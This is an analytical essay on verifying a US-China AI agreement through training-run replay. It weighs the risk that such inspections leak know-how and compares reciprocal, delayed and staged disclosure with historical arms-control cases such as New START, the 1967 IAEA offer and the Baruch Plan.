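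Anthropic offered more inspection than OpenAI, although it is ahead in capability. This suggests that the leader does not always have the most to fear from inspection. However, two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the capability gap between them is small. Anthropic also has other reasons to accept inspection, since it presents itself as a careful developer and wants governments to make its competitors accept the same evaluators. Still, its behaviour shows that a leader can allow deep inspection when it can control where the information goes.

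### Rivals as inspectors

Anthropic's conduct suggests that it objects much more to rivals seeing its methods than to inspection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company will not publish but that evaluators may need. The company is far stricter towards Chinese competitors. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Anthropic bars companies with majority Chinese ownership from even ordinary use of its models, wherever they operate.

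Similarly, advanced companies in other industries, studied by Alcácer and Chung, were willing to have knowledgeable neighbours as long as those neighbours did not sell competing products.

Anthropic's dealings with METR, an outside evaluator, suggest that a leader fears inspection mainly when the findings could reach a follower. But METR's access is easier to accept than a treaty inspection would be. Anthropic volunteered and agreed to the evaluator, and no foreign government will impose penalties if METR finds a problem. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access, so it has a strong reason to protect their secrets. METR has not replayed a training run, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would permit that.

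A treaty would also need an inspector that both sides trust. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic see the conclusion but not most of the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic's customers may accept that, but a Chinese official would have to rely on an American nonprofit working under an American company's redaction rules. If China insisted on sending its own experts, Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence would also be a reason to keep it from them.

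Daley proposes a technical secretariat, governed jointly by both countries, to receive the records. This could work only if both countries trusted the secretariat to keep its findings confidential and report violations honestly. Daley also warns that distrust can escalate. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the demand increases the first state's fear.

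There is even less evidence that lagging developers would accept replay inspection. The embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI include no Chinese developer, and METR's exercise in early 2026 didn't include one either. Chinese developers have accepted other forms of scrutiny. Their government can require security assessments before they offer chatbots to the public, and many of them publish model weights and technical reports. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, though CAISI estimated a longer lag.

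In all these cases the developer or its own government controls what foreigners learn. Published weights let anyone test what a model can do, but they do not reveal the secrets about chips and distillation that a replay could. Chinese developers' openness is therefore poor evidence that they would accept a foreign inspector.

### Public support for a verified pause

Some leading developers say they would accept restraint if their rivals' compliance could be verified. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said a real pause would require major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could check. Amodei repeated the position on 6 December, supporting a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI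 Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Amodei thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", especially of a lasting one, but that governments should try.

A leader that always preferred racing to verified restraint would have no reason to take this position, except to protect its reputation. Yet Amodei also described a more realistic course that would need much less inspection. Democracies would slow their own development through regulation, while export controls, action against distillation and better laboratory security would hold China back enough for them to do so without losing their lead. Amodei's September essay likewise argued that coordinated pacing could allow time for safety without giving up the American lead. A leader that can keep its rival behind by these means has less need to inspect the rival's data centres or open its own to inspection.

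Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might also make China less willing to accept inspection. The controls would give Chinese developers more to hide about where their chips came from, and the crackdown would make evidence of copying more damaging. But the reply to the AI Futures Project's critic implies that China would be more eager for a deal if it fell further behind. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the treaty would protect Chinese companies from punishment for what inspectors happened to find.

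A leader risks little by supporting inspection while it expects the other side to refuse. The United States demanded intrusive inspections in the missile and chemical weapons talks when Soviet agreement seemed unlikely, and reduced its demands after the Soviet Union accepted the principle. AI companies have not been in that position, because China has not offered to let foreign inspectors replay its training runs in return for access to theirs. If it did, American developers and intelligence agencies would have to decide which of their own records to open. Judging by the missile and chemical talks, they would probably ask for narrower inspections before refusing altogether.

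## Reciprocal access and exchanges of knowledge

A leader that objects to one-sided disclosure could ask for access in return. If the United States and China each replayed the other's training runs, American developers would learn something in exchange for the methods they exposed. A treaty could let each side replay the same share of the other's runs, but it could not guarantee that both sides would learn or gain equally, because neither knows beforehand what the other's records contain.

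### Equal shares and unequal lessons

Equal access is hard to define when one programme is larger than the other. Suppose the leader declares 10,000 segments a year and the follower 1,000. Forbidden work that takes up 50 segments would make up 5% of the follower's programme, so 59 random replays would have a 95% chance of sampling some of it. The same work would make up only 0.5% of the leader's programme, and the verifier would need about 600 replays for the same chance. Replaying about 6% of each programme gives both sides the same assurance, but it exposes ten times as many of the leader's segments as the follower's. If the treaty instead allowed 59 replays on each side, the follower would have only a 26% chance of catching the leader.

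Ten times as many segments probably wouldn't teach the follower ten times as much, since segments from one run share most of their settings. The follower might still learn a good deal more than the leader. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, an inspection of the leader raised the follower's capability by 0.5, and an inspection of the follower raised the leader's by 0.1. The table shows the result when both inspections take place, and how it changes if the leader learns more.

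| Leader learns | Follower learns | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.86 (−14%) | 1.57 (+57%) |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.48 (no change) | 1.45 (+45%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.75 (+28%) | 1.28 (+28%) |

Reciprocity reduces the leader's loss from 22% to 14%. The leader breaks even when it learns 0.25, half of what the follower learns, because in this example a firm's own progress matters twice as much to it as its rival's. In general, the leader gains if what it learns, divided by what the follower learns, exceeds β/α. Between hostile states, β may be close to α. If β is 0.9 and α is still 1, the leader has to learn 0.45 to break even, almost as much as the follower learns.

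A follower that has developed efficient methods because it lacked chips might well teach the leader half as much as it learns from the leader. But compensating the leader with know-how also makes the leader's AI more capable. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this would add to the risk that the treaty is supposed to reduce, unless the treaty also capped what the leader could do with what it learned.

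### Making up the difference

The leader could accept losing some know-how in return for assurance that the follower is keeping to the treaty. The earlier treaty example counted only leaks from the leader, and the leader accepted inspection once the chance of disaster per unit of time exceeded 0.46. Counting the 0.1 that the leader learns from the follower lowers that threshold to 0.37. If the leader learned 0.25, the threshold would fall to 0.25, the same as for an inspection that leaked no know-how.

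Where the danger is too low for assurance alone to make the leader accept the exchange, the follower could compensate the leader. The leader loses 0.62 from the two-way exchange and the follower gains 0.57, so the follower's gain would not quite cover the leader's loss. It just would if the leader learned 0.12 instead of 0.1. Compensation could be money or a concession, such as opening a market to the leader's companies or lifting a restriction on mineral exports. Arms-control negotiators have long considered such interests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that talks on monitoring involved pressure both to protect commercial secrets and national industrial competitiveness and to make the monitoring effective.

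The follower could also promise to use only part of what it learned. If it gave up 0.3 of the 0.5 it had learned, for example by training smaller models than its new methods allowed, the leader's profit would return to 4.48, and the follower would still be 16% better off than without the exchange. However, the follower learns the methods at inspection but has to keep its promise for years. A leader that doubts it will do so will largely discount the promise.

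### Missile tests under New START

The United States and Russia agreed on an exchange of this kind in New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. When a country tests a missile, instruments on board transmit measurements of the flight, called telemetry. The treaty's predecessor, START I, had required both sides to broadcast telemetry unencrypted from every flight test, with limited exceptions, and to exchange the recordings. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia argued during the New START talks that it should no longer have to share these data, because it was building new missiles and the United States was not. Russia had more unfinished work to reveal, though it was not ahead of the United States overall. A leading AI developer would have the same complaint about equal access.

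The negotiators kept the obligation equal but made it much smaller. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* describes an annual exchange "on a parity basis" covering up to five launches. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments settled practical questions, set the number each year. It chose one launch per side in every decision from 2012 to 2019.

The testing side also decided which launches to open. Under the telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense has published, a country that was considering a launch for the exchange had to announce its radio frequencies beforehand and leave the signal unencrypted. It could hide the signal from any other launch by any method. For the chosen launches, the testing side had to explain how to decode the recording, including the position of each measurement in the data. The annex excluded data from re-entry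 vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere.

These rules protected Russia well. A critic in The Daily Signal predicted that Moscow would share data on its ageing missiles and withhold data from tests of new ones, and the annex did not prevent this. The United States could tolerate the risk because New START did not limit new types of missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* adds that neither side needed the telemetry to check any particular limit, though it gave each some insight into the other's weapons.

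A replay treaty could not copy this solution because its verifier needs the data to check compliance. A developer that chose which segments to open would leave out the forbidden ones, so the verifier would have no chance of catching it, however many segments the developer opened. Self-chosen disclosures could therefore build confidence between the two sides only if they supplemented random replays.

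Reciprocity also gave each side a way to respond when the other stopped cooperating. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The State Department (2025) calls the suspension legally invalid and says that Russia then broke its duty to exchange telemetry. Inside Defense reported that the United States stopped providing its own telemetry in June 2023. Threatening to withhold information works only if the other side still wants the next exchange. A lagging AI developer that had already learned the leader's best methods might lose little by ending the exchange, and the leader could not take those methods back.

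Equal terms may not appeal to the weaker party either. New START expired in February 2026, and the American government wanted China to join any new talks. According to The Durango Herald, China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, answered that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage because its capabilities were not on the same scale as those of the United States or Russia. A lagging AI developer could make the same objection to inspections on equal terms, though Shen was speaking only about weapons reductions.

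### The American offer of 1967

Equal access can also answer a commercial objection, even when nobody expects it to be equally valuable to everyone. During the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, industrial countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would enter their civilian nuclear plants but not those of the nuclear powers. According to a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 2025), West Germany and Italy said that France might escape even the existing European inspections and gain a commercial advantage, while Japan thought that the IAEA's methods were too intrusive and would endanger the growth of its nuclear industry.

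On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer. Carter (1978) explained in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate* that Johnson had wanted to show that inspections would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. A West German reactor builder might still worry that inspectors would see its designs, but its American competitors would run the same risk.

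Canada had objected that the inspection rules discriminated against countries without the bomb, but it dropped the objection when it learned that Johnson's offer was coming. The other allies welcomed the announcement but did not settle their differences. According to ACDA, at a meeting a few days later West Germany would accept only one of the three draft texts under discussion, and Italy would accept none. Both also cared about the future of the European inspection system, which the offer did not address.

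In practice the United States gave up little. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) reports that all five recognised nuclear powers eventually signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA, and that the American and British agreements came closest to Johnson's promise. Carter was still asking the Senate to approve the American agreement more than ten years after the offer. The IAEA then carried out very few inspections under any of the agreements, mainly because inspections cost money and produced almost no useful information about a country that already had the bomb. An American laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering all nuclear material in the five powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, when the IAEA was using 8,200 for all its work.

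An AI leader would give up more by making the same offer, because inspectors under a treaty on AI training would have most reason to examine the leader's largest runs. The leader might try to copy Johnson's exemption for national security, but that exemption could cover much of its most advanced training, and the follower would then ask for an equally broad one. The leader would also put its know-how at greater risk if it opened its runs to a competitor's government, since the 1967 offer opened American plants only to an international agency.

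### Discoveries in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a paper by Stafford and Trager that the Centre for the Governance of AI summarises, models a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. No court or world government enforces the deal, so each side keeps to it only as long as doing so serves it better than racing.

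Stafford and Trager find that an exchange of technology can keep a follower out of the race where a promise of money would not be credible. Suppose the leader promises a yearly payment if the follower stays out. The leader keeps advancing, and after some years the follower is too far behind to threaten a race. The leader can then stop paying, so a follower that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement.

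They also find that when the rewards for being first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. An example much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place nothing. If the follower agrees to leave the race, the leader will share a package of discoveries that is worth 30 to the follower and reduces the leader's payoff by 20 through lost advantage. The leader gains from the deal if the follower's chance of winning the race is above 20%, and the follower gains if that chance is below 30%.

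| Gap | Follower's chance of winning | Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | Race | Accept package | Race |
| Medium | 25% | Offer package | Accept package | Deal |
| Small | 45% | Offer package | Race | Race |

When the gap is large, the leader would rather run a 5% risk of losing than give up 20. The follower would rather race than accept the exchange when the gap is small. Offering more knowledge might persuade a close follower, but a leader that is only just ahead has little more to share. Offering less might work with a distant follower, but the leader would have little reason to keep sharing, because the follower could not punish the leader for stopping by racing.

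Replay inspection is a poor way for the leader to share discoveries in return for the follower's restraint. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares discoveries that differ from the technology the follower gives up, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with nuclear power to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. A replay reveals how the leader trains its models, which may be the knowledge the follower would need to return to the race. The leader also can't choose what it shares if the runs to be replayed are sampled at random. However, bargains in Stafford and Trager's model can survive even if neither side monitors the other perfectly. A treaty that rewarded the follower's restraint with separately chosen discoveries might therefore need fewer replays, so the leader would expose less.

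The leader would still have to find discoveries that it could share safely. Safety methods are an obvious candidate, since the leader benefits if its rival avoids accidents. During the Cold War, the United States had a similar interest in the Soviet Union keeping control of its own weapons, and the two countries cooperated on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on this case but warns that helping China make its AI safer could also make that AI more capable. It suggests that discussing procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents would be safer than discussing technical subjects.

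Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, explains in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why some safety technologies are harder to share than others. A country can describe a simple device in general terms, and the recipient's engineers can build their own version. A complex system requires tacit knowledge, which experts pass on by working through problems together. The longer they talk about how the system fits a particular weapon, the more likely they are to reveal something about the weapon. Ding therefore stresses trust between the two countries' scientists, which takes years to develop.

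Much AI safety work is complex. A developer could reveal little by giving a rival a list of dangerous requests that a model should refuse. But to explain how to train a model to refuse them reliably, it might have to describe the training data, the order of the training stages and the failed attempts. A follower would find these details useful for other purposes. The need for tacit knowledge protects a leader if a log leaks, but it makes deliberate help riskier because the leader has to send people who know more than they are supposed to share.

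### Publishing nearly everything

The AI Futures Project proposes publishing almost all research to end the bargaining over who learns what. In its plan for an American-Chinese agreement, companies would do their AI research in monitored data centres, and the public could see the code, documentation and experiments. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on unfinished models.

Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would allow training methods to be shared while keeping the weights secret. At that rate, a 10-megabyte file of training code could be sent in ten seconds, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would take almost twelve days. Companies and outsiders would bid for the outgoing capacity, and everything sent would go into a public database, so a thief could not take over the connection for that long without being noticed.

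This arrangement would give everyone equal access, but the leader would fare worst in the exchange. The group roughly estimates that two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak. Publication would inform all of the leader's rivals, including its competitors at home, whereas a replay by one foreign government might inform only one set of them. The group admits that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan.

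Its main argument for publication is that open research can be governed better. Officials who regulate secret research have to rely on the companies' own employees, who have a stake in what the officials conclude. If the research were public, academics and competitors could check a developer's argument that its system was safe. Anyone trying to cheat would also find it harder to predict what thousands of outsiders might notice than what a few overworked auditors would look for.

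Publication would also weaken the incentive to race. The group gives the example of new designs in which a model reasons in a form that people cannot read. A company may pursue them because it fears that a competitor will pursue them first. If every company could see the others' research, each would know whether a competitor had started, and none could keep the resulting advantage. This argument applies only to advantages in methods. Companies could still compete for chips, and a leader with more chips would also benefit from the methods others publish, so the plan needs separate limits on computing power.

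A METR researcher who helped produce the organization's report on risks at four AI companies supports the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each question by its connection to the risk under study, and it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the answers. When more people saw the material, they raised points that the group had missed. The researcher nevertheless expects a more limited system of outside auditors, because full publication would wipe out companies' valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China.

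Under the plan, published methods would also help secret projects that ignored the agreement, a risk that anyone drafting a treaty on replay would have to take seriously. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. It would also slow all algorithmic research, which would leave covert projects with less new knowledge to use. A government that considered covert projects the greater danger would have good reason to prefer secrecy.

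If such a plan ever took effect, the leader would have few secret training methods left for a replay to expose. The follower's fears would remain, and might grow, because a public record of its experiments could reveal its chip problems and any copied answers.

### Exchanges between competing companies

Companies in the same country would have to consider antitrust law before agreeing to replay each other's runs. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private exchange of confidential plans can help competitors coordinate. In the 1969 *Container Corporation* case, the Supreme Court held that box makers had broken the law by exchanging price information, even though they had not agreed on what prices to charge. The case concerned prices rather than training methods, but a replay log could show when a competitor's next model would be ready and how much the competitor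 had spent.

Antitrust law is more lenient toward joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of the venture face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. An exchange of safety methods might qualify, but it becomes harder to defend if the companies also promise to slow down, because that promise directly limits competition between them.

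In the 1950s, American car makers agreed to share patents on devices that reduced exhaust pollution without charging each other. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to avoid competing over the devices and had delayed introducing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt and accepted restrictions on further exchanges of confidential research. Two AI companies that traded discoveries for restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's model, would risk the same accusation even if their aim was to prevent a disaster.

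The two companies could lower their legal risk by hiring an independent inspector to replay both companies' training runs and tell each only whether the other had complied. This would keep the details of each company's plans from the other, but it would not make it legal for them to agree to slow down. A law requiring the inspections would give firmer protection, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

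## Delayed and staged disclosure

Even a fair exchange shows each side the other's current methods. A treaty could limit the damage by delaying or staging access. Under *delay*, developers commit to their records now and the verifier replays them months later, when the methods have lost much of their value. Under *staging*, access starts narrow and widens as each side keeps its promises. Delay depends on secrets losing value over time, while staging depends on trust growing, so one may work where the other fails.

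### Committing now and replaying later

Delaying inspection requires little new technology, because replay designs already separate the commitment from the check. In Cankaya's proposed system, the verifier can challenge random samples "at any future point in time", as long as the fingerprints and records still exist. The fingerprints stop the prover from rewriting its records during the wait, and a prover that cannot produce a requested record fails the check. The prover would also have to keep some of the original chips and software working, because an exact replay depends on both.

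Waiting can even improve the check. Cankaya points out that verifiers can screen old records again with newer software, so a cheating developer has to evade detection by programs that don't exist yet. But better software may also extract more know-how from an honest developer's old log.

A delay protects a leading developer more when its secrets lose value quickly. Suppose a secret loses half its value every six months, so that a quarter remains after a year's delay. This would happen if a follower independently discovered about 11% of the leader's remaining secrets each month, taking almost nine months on average to find any given one. Real secrets differ in difficulty, so those still undiscovered after a year would mostly be the hardest to find, such as methods that took thousands of experiments. A follower short of chips would gain most from seeing these methods.

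For a single method, the earlier estimate of the leader's loss needs only one more term. If the verifier waits *D* months, the leader loses on average

p × u × max(0, T − h − D)

months of exclusive use. In the earlier example, the follower would have needed ten months to get the method working by itself and three months to get a leaked version working, and the leader's expected loss was 2.1 months. A three-month delay reduces that to 1.2 months, and a seven-month delay removes it. The delay can be shorter than the time the follower needs for its own discovery, because the follower also needs time to use what it sees.

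CAISI estimates that one leading Chinese model is about eight months behind the frontier. If the leader's methods were disclosed eight months after a training run, a follower in that position would already have roughly reached the capability level of that run. It might still learn something from the methods, since it could have reached that level another way, such as by distillation. Negotiators would also have to allow for a follower that advances more slowly than the leader did. Such a follower would need more than eight months to reach that level, and the time it needs is harder to measure than its current lag.

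A fixed delay also limits how far ahead in methods the leader can get. If records open after eight months and the follower needs three more to apply them, the follower can stay within about eleven months of the leader on any method that a replay reveals. A leader that hopes for a two-year lead would lose much of it, and would ask for a longer delay.

Delay protects followers less than leaders, because many of the secrets followers guard stay sensitive for a long time. A data centre will still be in the same place a year later, and evidence of smuggled chips will still be incriminating. Delay can hide some temporary weaknesses, such as a shortage of memory chips or a fault in an early domestic processor, but a treaty that offered only delay would mainly address the leader's objection.

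### What can happen during the wait

A violation also stays hidden for longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows almost fivefold in eight months. A developer that started with a model capable of 27-hour tasks, the longest that public models can do on METR's newer tests, and secretly kept training could reach tasks of about three working weeks before anyone replayed its first forbidden run.

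| Delay | Value left in a secret (half-life of six months) | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 50% | 3.2-fold |
| 8 months | 40% | 4.7-fold |
| 12 months | 25% | 10-fold |

The growth rate is fairly certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With an error of that size, growth over eight months would be between about four and five and a half times. The task lengths are less certain, and one plausible systematic error would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

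Growth in task length does not directly measure growth in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed the easy stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes, long ago, so another fivefold increase probably represents a substantial gain. A secret project might advance more slowly than the public trend, since it would have to hide its chips and could not recruit openly.

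Late discovery weakens deterrence even if the verifier eventually catches every violation. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that the threat of discovery deters cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a developer would gain 40 by cheating, the penalty is 100, and the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting the violation. With immediate replay, the expected penalty is 95, which deters cheating. If replay comes eight months later, and secret progress in that time gives the developer a 60% chance of becoming too strong to punish, the expected penalty falls to 38, which is less than the gain. Replaying more segments barely helps, because even certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to 40.

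Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In one version of their model, a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time L. Two equally capable firms have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research, at speed g, although they could move at a top speed of 1. If one secretly races at top speed, its rival notices only after L and then races too. By then the first firm has gained a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps because both firms now move at the same speed.

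Whether the longer concealment breaks the agreement depends on the risk of disaster. When that risk is low, firms race no matter how quickly they would be found out. When it is high, mutual restraint can survive any lag L, because even a firm that could cheat unseen would be too afraid of disaster to do so. At intermediate risk, restraint holds only if L stays below a cutoff.

For the earlier treaty example, in which both firms held to half speed, their formulas give the following cutoffs. Time is in the model's units, which do not convert into months.

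| Chance of disaster per unit of time | Longest concealment that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None |
| 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 1.13 |
| 0.45 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 or more | Any |

In the same example, a developer whose violation stayed hidden for one unit of time would gain a lead of 0.5, cutting its rival's profit by 22%. The leader lost the same percentage when an inspection raised the follower's capability by 0.5. A leader that insists on delaying disclosure to avoid such a leak may therefore lose just as much from a violation it discovers too late.

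One difference between the model and delayed replay makes delay look worse than it is. In the model, hidden capabilities stay hidden and earn nothing until a firm deploys them. A real cheat that released its forbidden AI model would alert its rival at once, without any replay, so the delay matters mainly for AI models that a developer keeps to itself. The model also omits one harm of delay. A developer could use a hidden AI model to speed up its own research, and its lead would then keep growing after the discovery.

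Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. Under a treaty, evaluators could report immediately on what unreleased models can do, while the replay that exposes training methods is delayed. Network taps could also immediately show that a data centre had used far more computation than its owner declared. These early warnings would help enforce limits on capability or computing power. They are less useful for a rule about content, such as a ban on training with weapons research, because the evidence of a breach is in the records.

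A prompt report can still leave questions open. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations. If such redactions expired after a year, outsiders could check the evaluator's judgment against the evidence, and expecting this would give the evaluator more reason to be careful.

Delaying disclosure works when the follower would soon have found the methods anyway and a late penalty would still hurt the violator. It fails when one undetected run could decide the race, which is also when a leader most wants to keep its methods secret.

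### The stages proposed in 1946

American officials faced the same problem with atomic energy. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They believed only international agreements could prevent a dangerous arms race. Their view shaped the plan that a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal produced in March 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that could make explosives.

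The plan in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946) could not work unless the United States shared what it knew. Oppenheimer and the other consultants recognised that this knowledge was part of the American monopoly and that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's bomb, so they proposed releasing it in stages. The report foresees at least four. In the first, while the United Nations discussed the proposal, governments would receive only what they needed to judge whether it could work.

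Control over physical things would also move in stages. In the Nuclear Museum's copy of the text, the authority starts with raw materials, then moves to industrial production and finally to explosives. The United States did not have to stop making bombs when the plan was proposed or took effect, and American leaders would decide later how long to continue. The plan offered great security against surprise attack once fully in operation, but Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* includes a warning that adopting it would take considerable time and putting it into operation still longer.

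Baruch made the order stricter when he presented the American proposal that June. *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister, quotes the conditions. States would first have to agree on a control system, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. After that, bomb manufacture would stop, the United States would dispose of its existing bombs and the authority would receive the full know-how. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the final condition as the authority's ability to ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

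Under this plan, the Soviet Union would give up its own route to the bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Soviet mines and plants would come under outside control in the early stages, but the United States could go on producing weapons until the controls were judged adequate. Soviet delegates objected that the plan postponed everything essential, because the bomb would be eliminated only after a series of slow and difficult conditions had been met.

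The Gromyko Plan reversed the order. The American diplomat Smith reported from Moscow that it also called for destroying existing stocks, so the United States would have given up its bombs before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Each government asked the other to give up its main advantage first.

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* records that the commission discussing these proposals was instructed to proceed in stages, each meant to build confidence for the next. The delegates never agreed on how to begin. A better sequence might not have saved the talks. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe find that American support for radical control schemes could also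 be tenuous and cynical. The Soviet Union had also refused inspectors for reasons that a different sequence would not have removed.

The case shows how a shrinking lead undermines staged disclosure. If the American nuclear monopoly was going to last only three or four years, a transition of similar length would have left the United States with little to disclose at the end. A follower with its own project could do better by waiting, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. AI leads are much shorter, mostly under a year by current measures, so the stages would have to be short for the leader's later concessions to matter to followers.

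### Who moves first

Dividing an exchange into stages limits how much the party that moves first can lose. Suppose the leader has know-how worth 60 to the follower and offers it in return for restraint that would leave the follower 30 worse off. If the leader hands over everything at the start, the follower does best by keeping the know-how and abandoning the restraint.

If the exchange is instead divided into six stages, the leader shares know-how worth 10 in each stage, and the follower then accepts restraint that lowers its payoff by 5. After receiving the first instalment, the follower could gain 5 by cheating, but it would lose the five remaining exchanges, each with a net value of 5, so it keeps its word. The leader risks only one instalment at a time instead of the whole amount.

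After the sixth and last instalment, the follower has nothing more to wait for and would save 5 by cheating. A leader that foresees this withholds the sixth instalment, which makes the fifth the last, and the same reasoning then applies to the fifth. In theory, this continues back to the first instalment, so the exchange never begins. It can work if both sides expect something valuable to continue after the last stage, such as protection from a dangerous race, and would lose it by cheating.

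Training methods are also hard to disclose in stages of equal value. One replayed segment might reveal the most valuable choice in a run, and the next hundred might add almost nothing. The leader may not know beforehand which segment will reveal the most, since that depends on what the follower already understands.

A developer can resume a paused training run, but it cannot take back a method that its rival has learned, and a state cannot take back the locations of its data centres once a rival knows them. A cautious sequence would therefore begin with pauses on both sides and leave irreversible disclosures until each side had seen the other comply for some time. The American plan of 1946 required irreversible disclosures from the Soviet Union early, because controlling uranium meant revealing where the mines and plants were. The United States would have halted its bomb production, which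 it could have restarted, late in the sequence.

### A staged agreement for AI

The most detailed staged proposal for AI comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An appendix describes six stages by which governments might get there, but Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as a plan.

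In the first stage, the two countries would issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and make limited declarations about chips. In the second, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Each side would also notify the other before major training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

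This order protects the leader's know-how for longest, which should make the early stages easier for American companies to accept. It is harder on a follower, because a Chinese developer with fragile or illicit chip supplies would especially want to hide its hardware and data-centre locations but would have to disclose them in the second stage, before any limit binds the leader. As in 1946, the weaker side would expose itself early in return for restraint that the stronger side had only promised.

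The fourth stage is far worse for the leader. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and risks leaking sensitive information through verification. They accept both because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. A technical body would collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and would have to pass them all, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The leader therefore could not count on a neutral inspectorate to withhold its findings from the follower.

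A ban on large runs would reduce the harm from such leaks while the ban lasted. A follower that learned a better training method could not legally use it in a run above the limit, though it could use it at once in smaller runs. The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. The follower would still have the method if the agreement collapsed.

The time the stages take could be a bigger problem. If each of the first three lasted a year, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double ten times at METR's rate, an increase of about a thousandfold, before any training limit applied. The trend may not continue for three years, but even at a third of that speed the increase would be tenfold. The draft's review conferences, held every three years, would be far too infrequent to decide when to move from one stage to the next.

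### Making later stages credible

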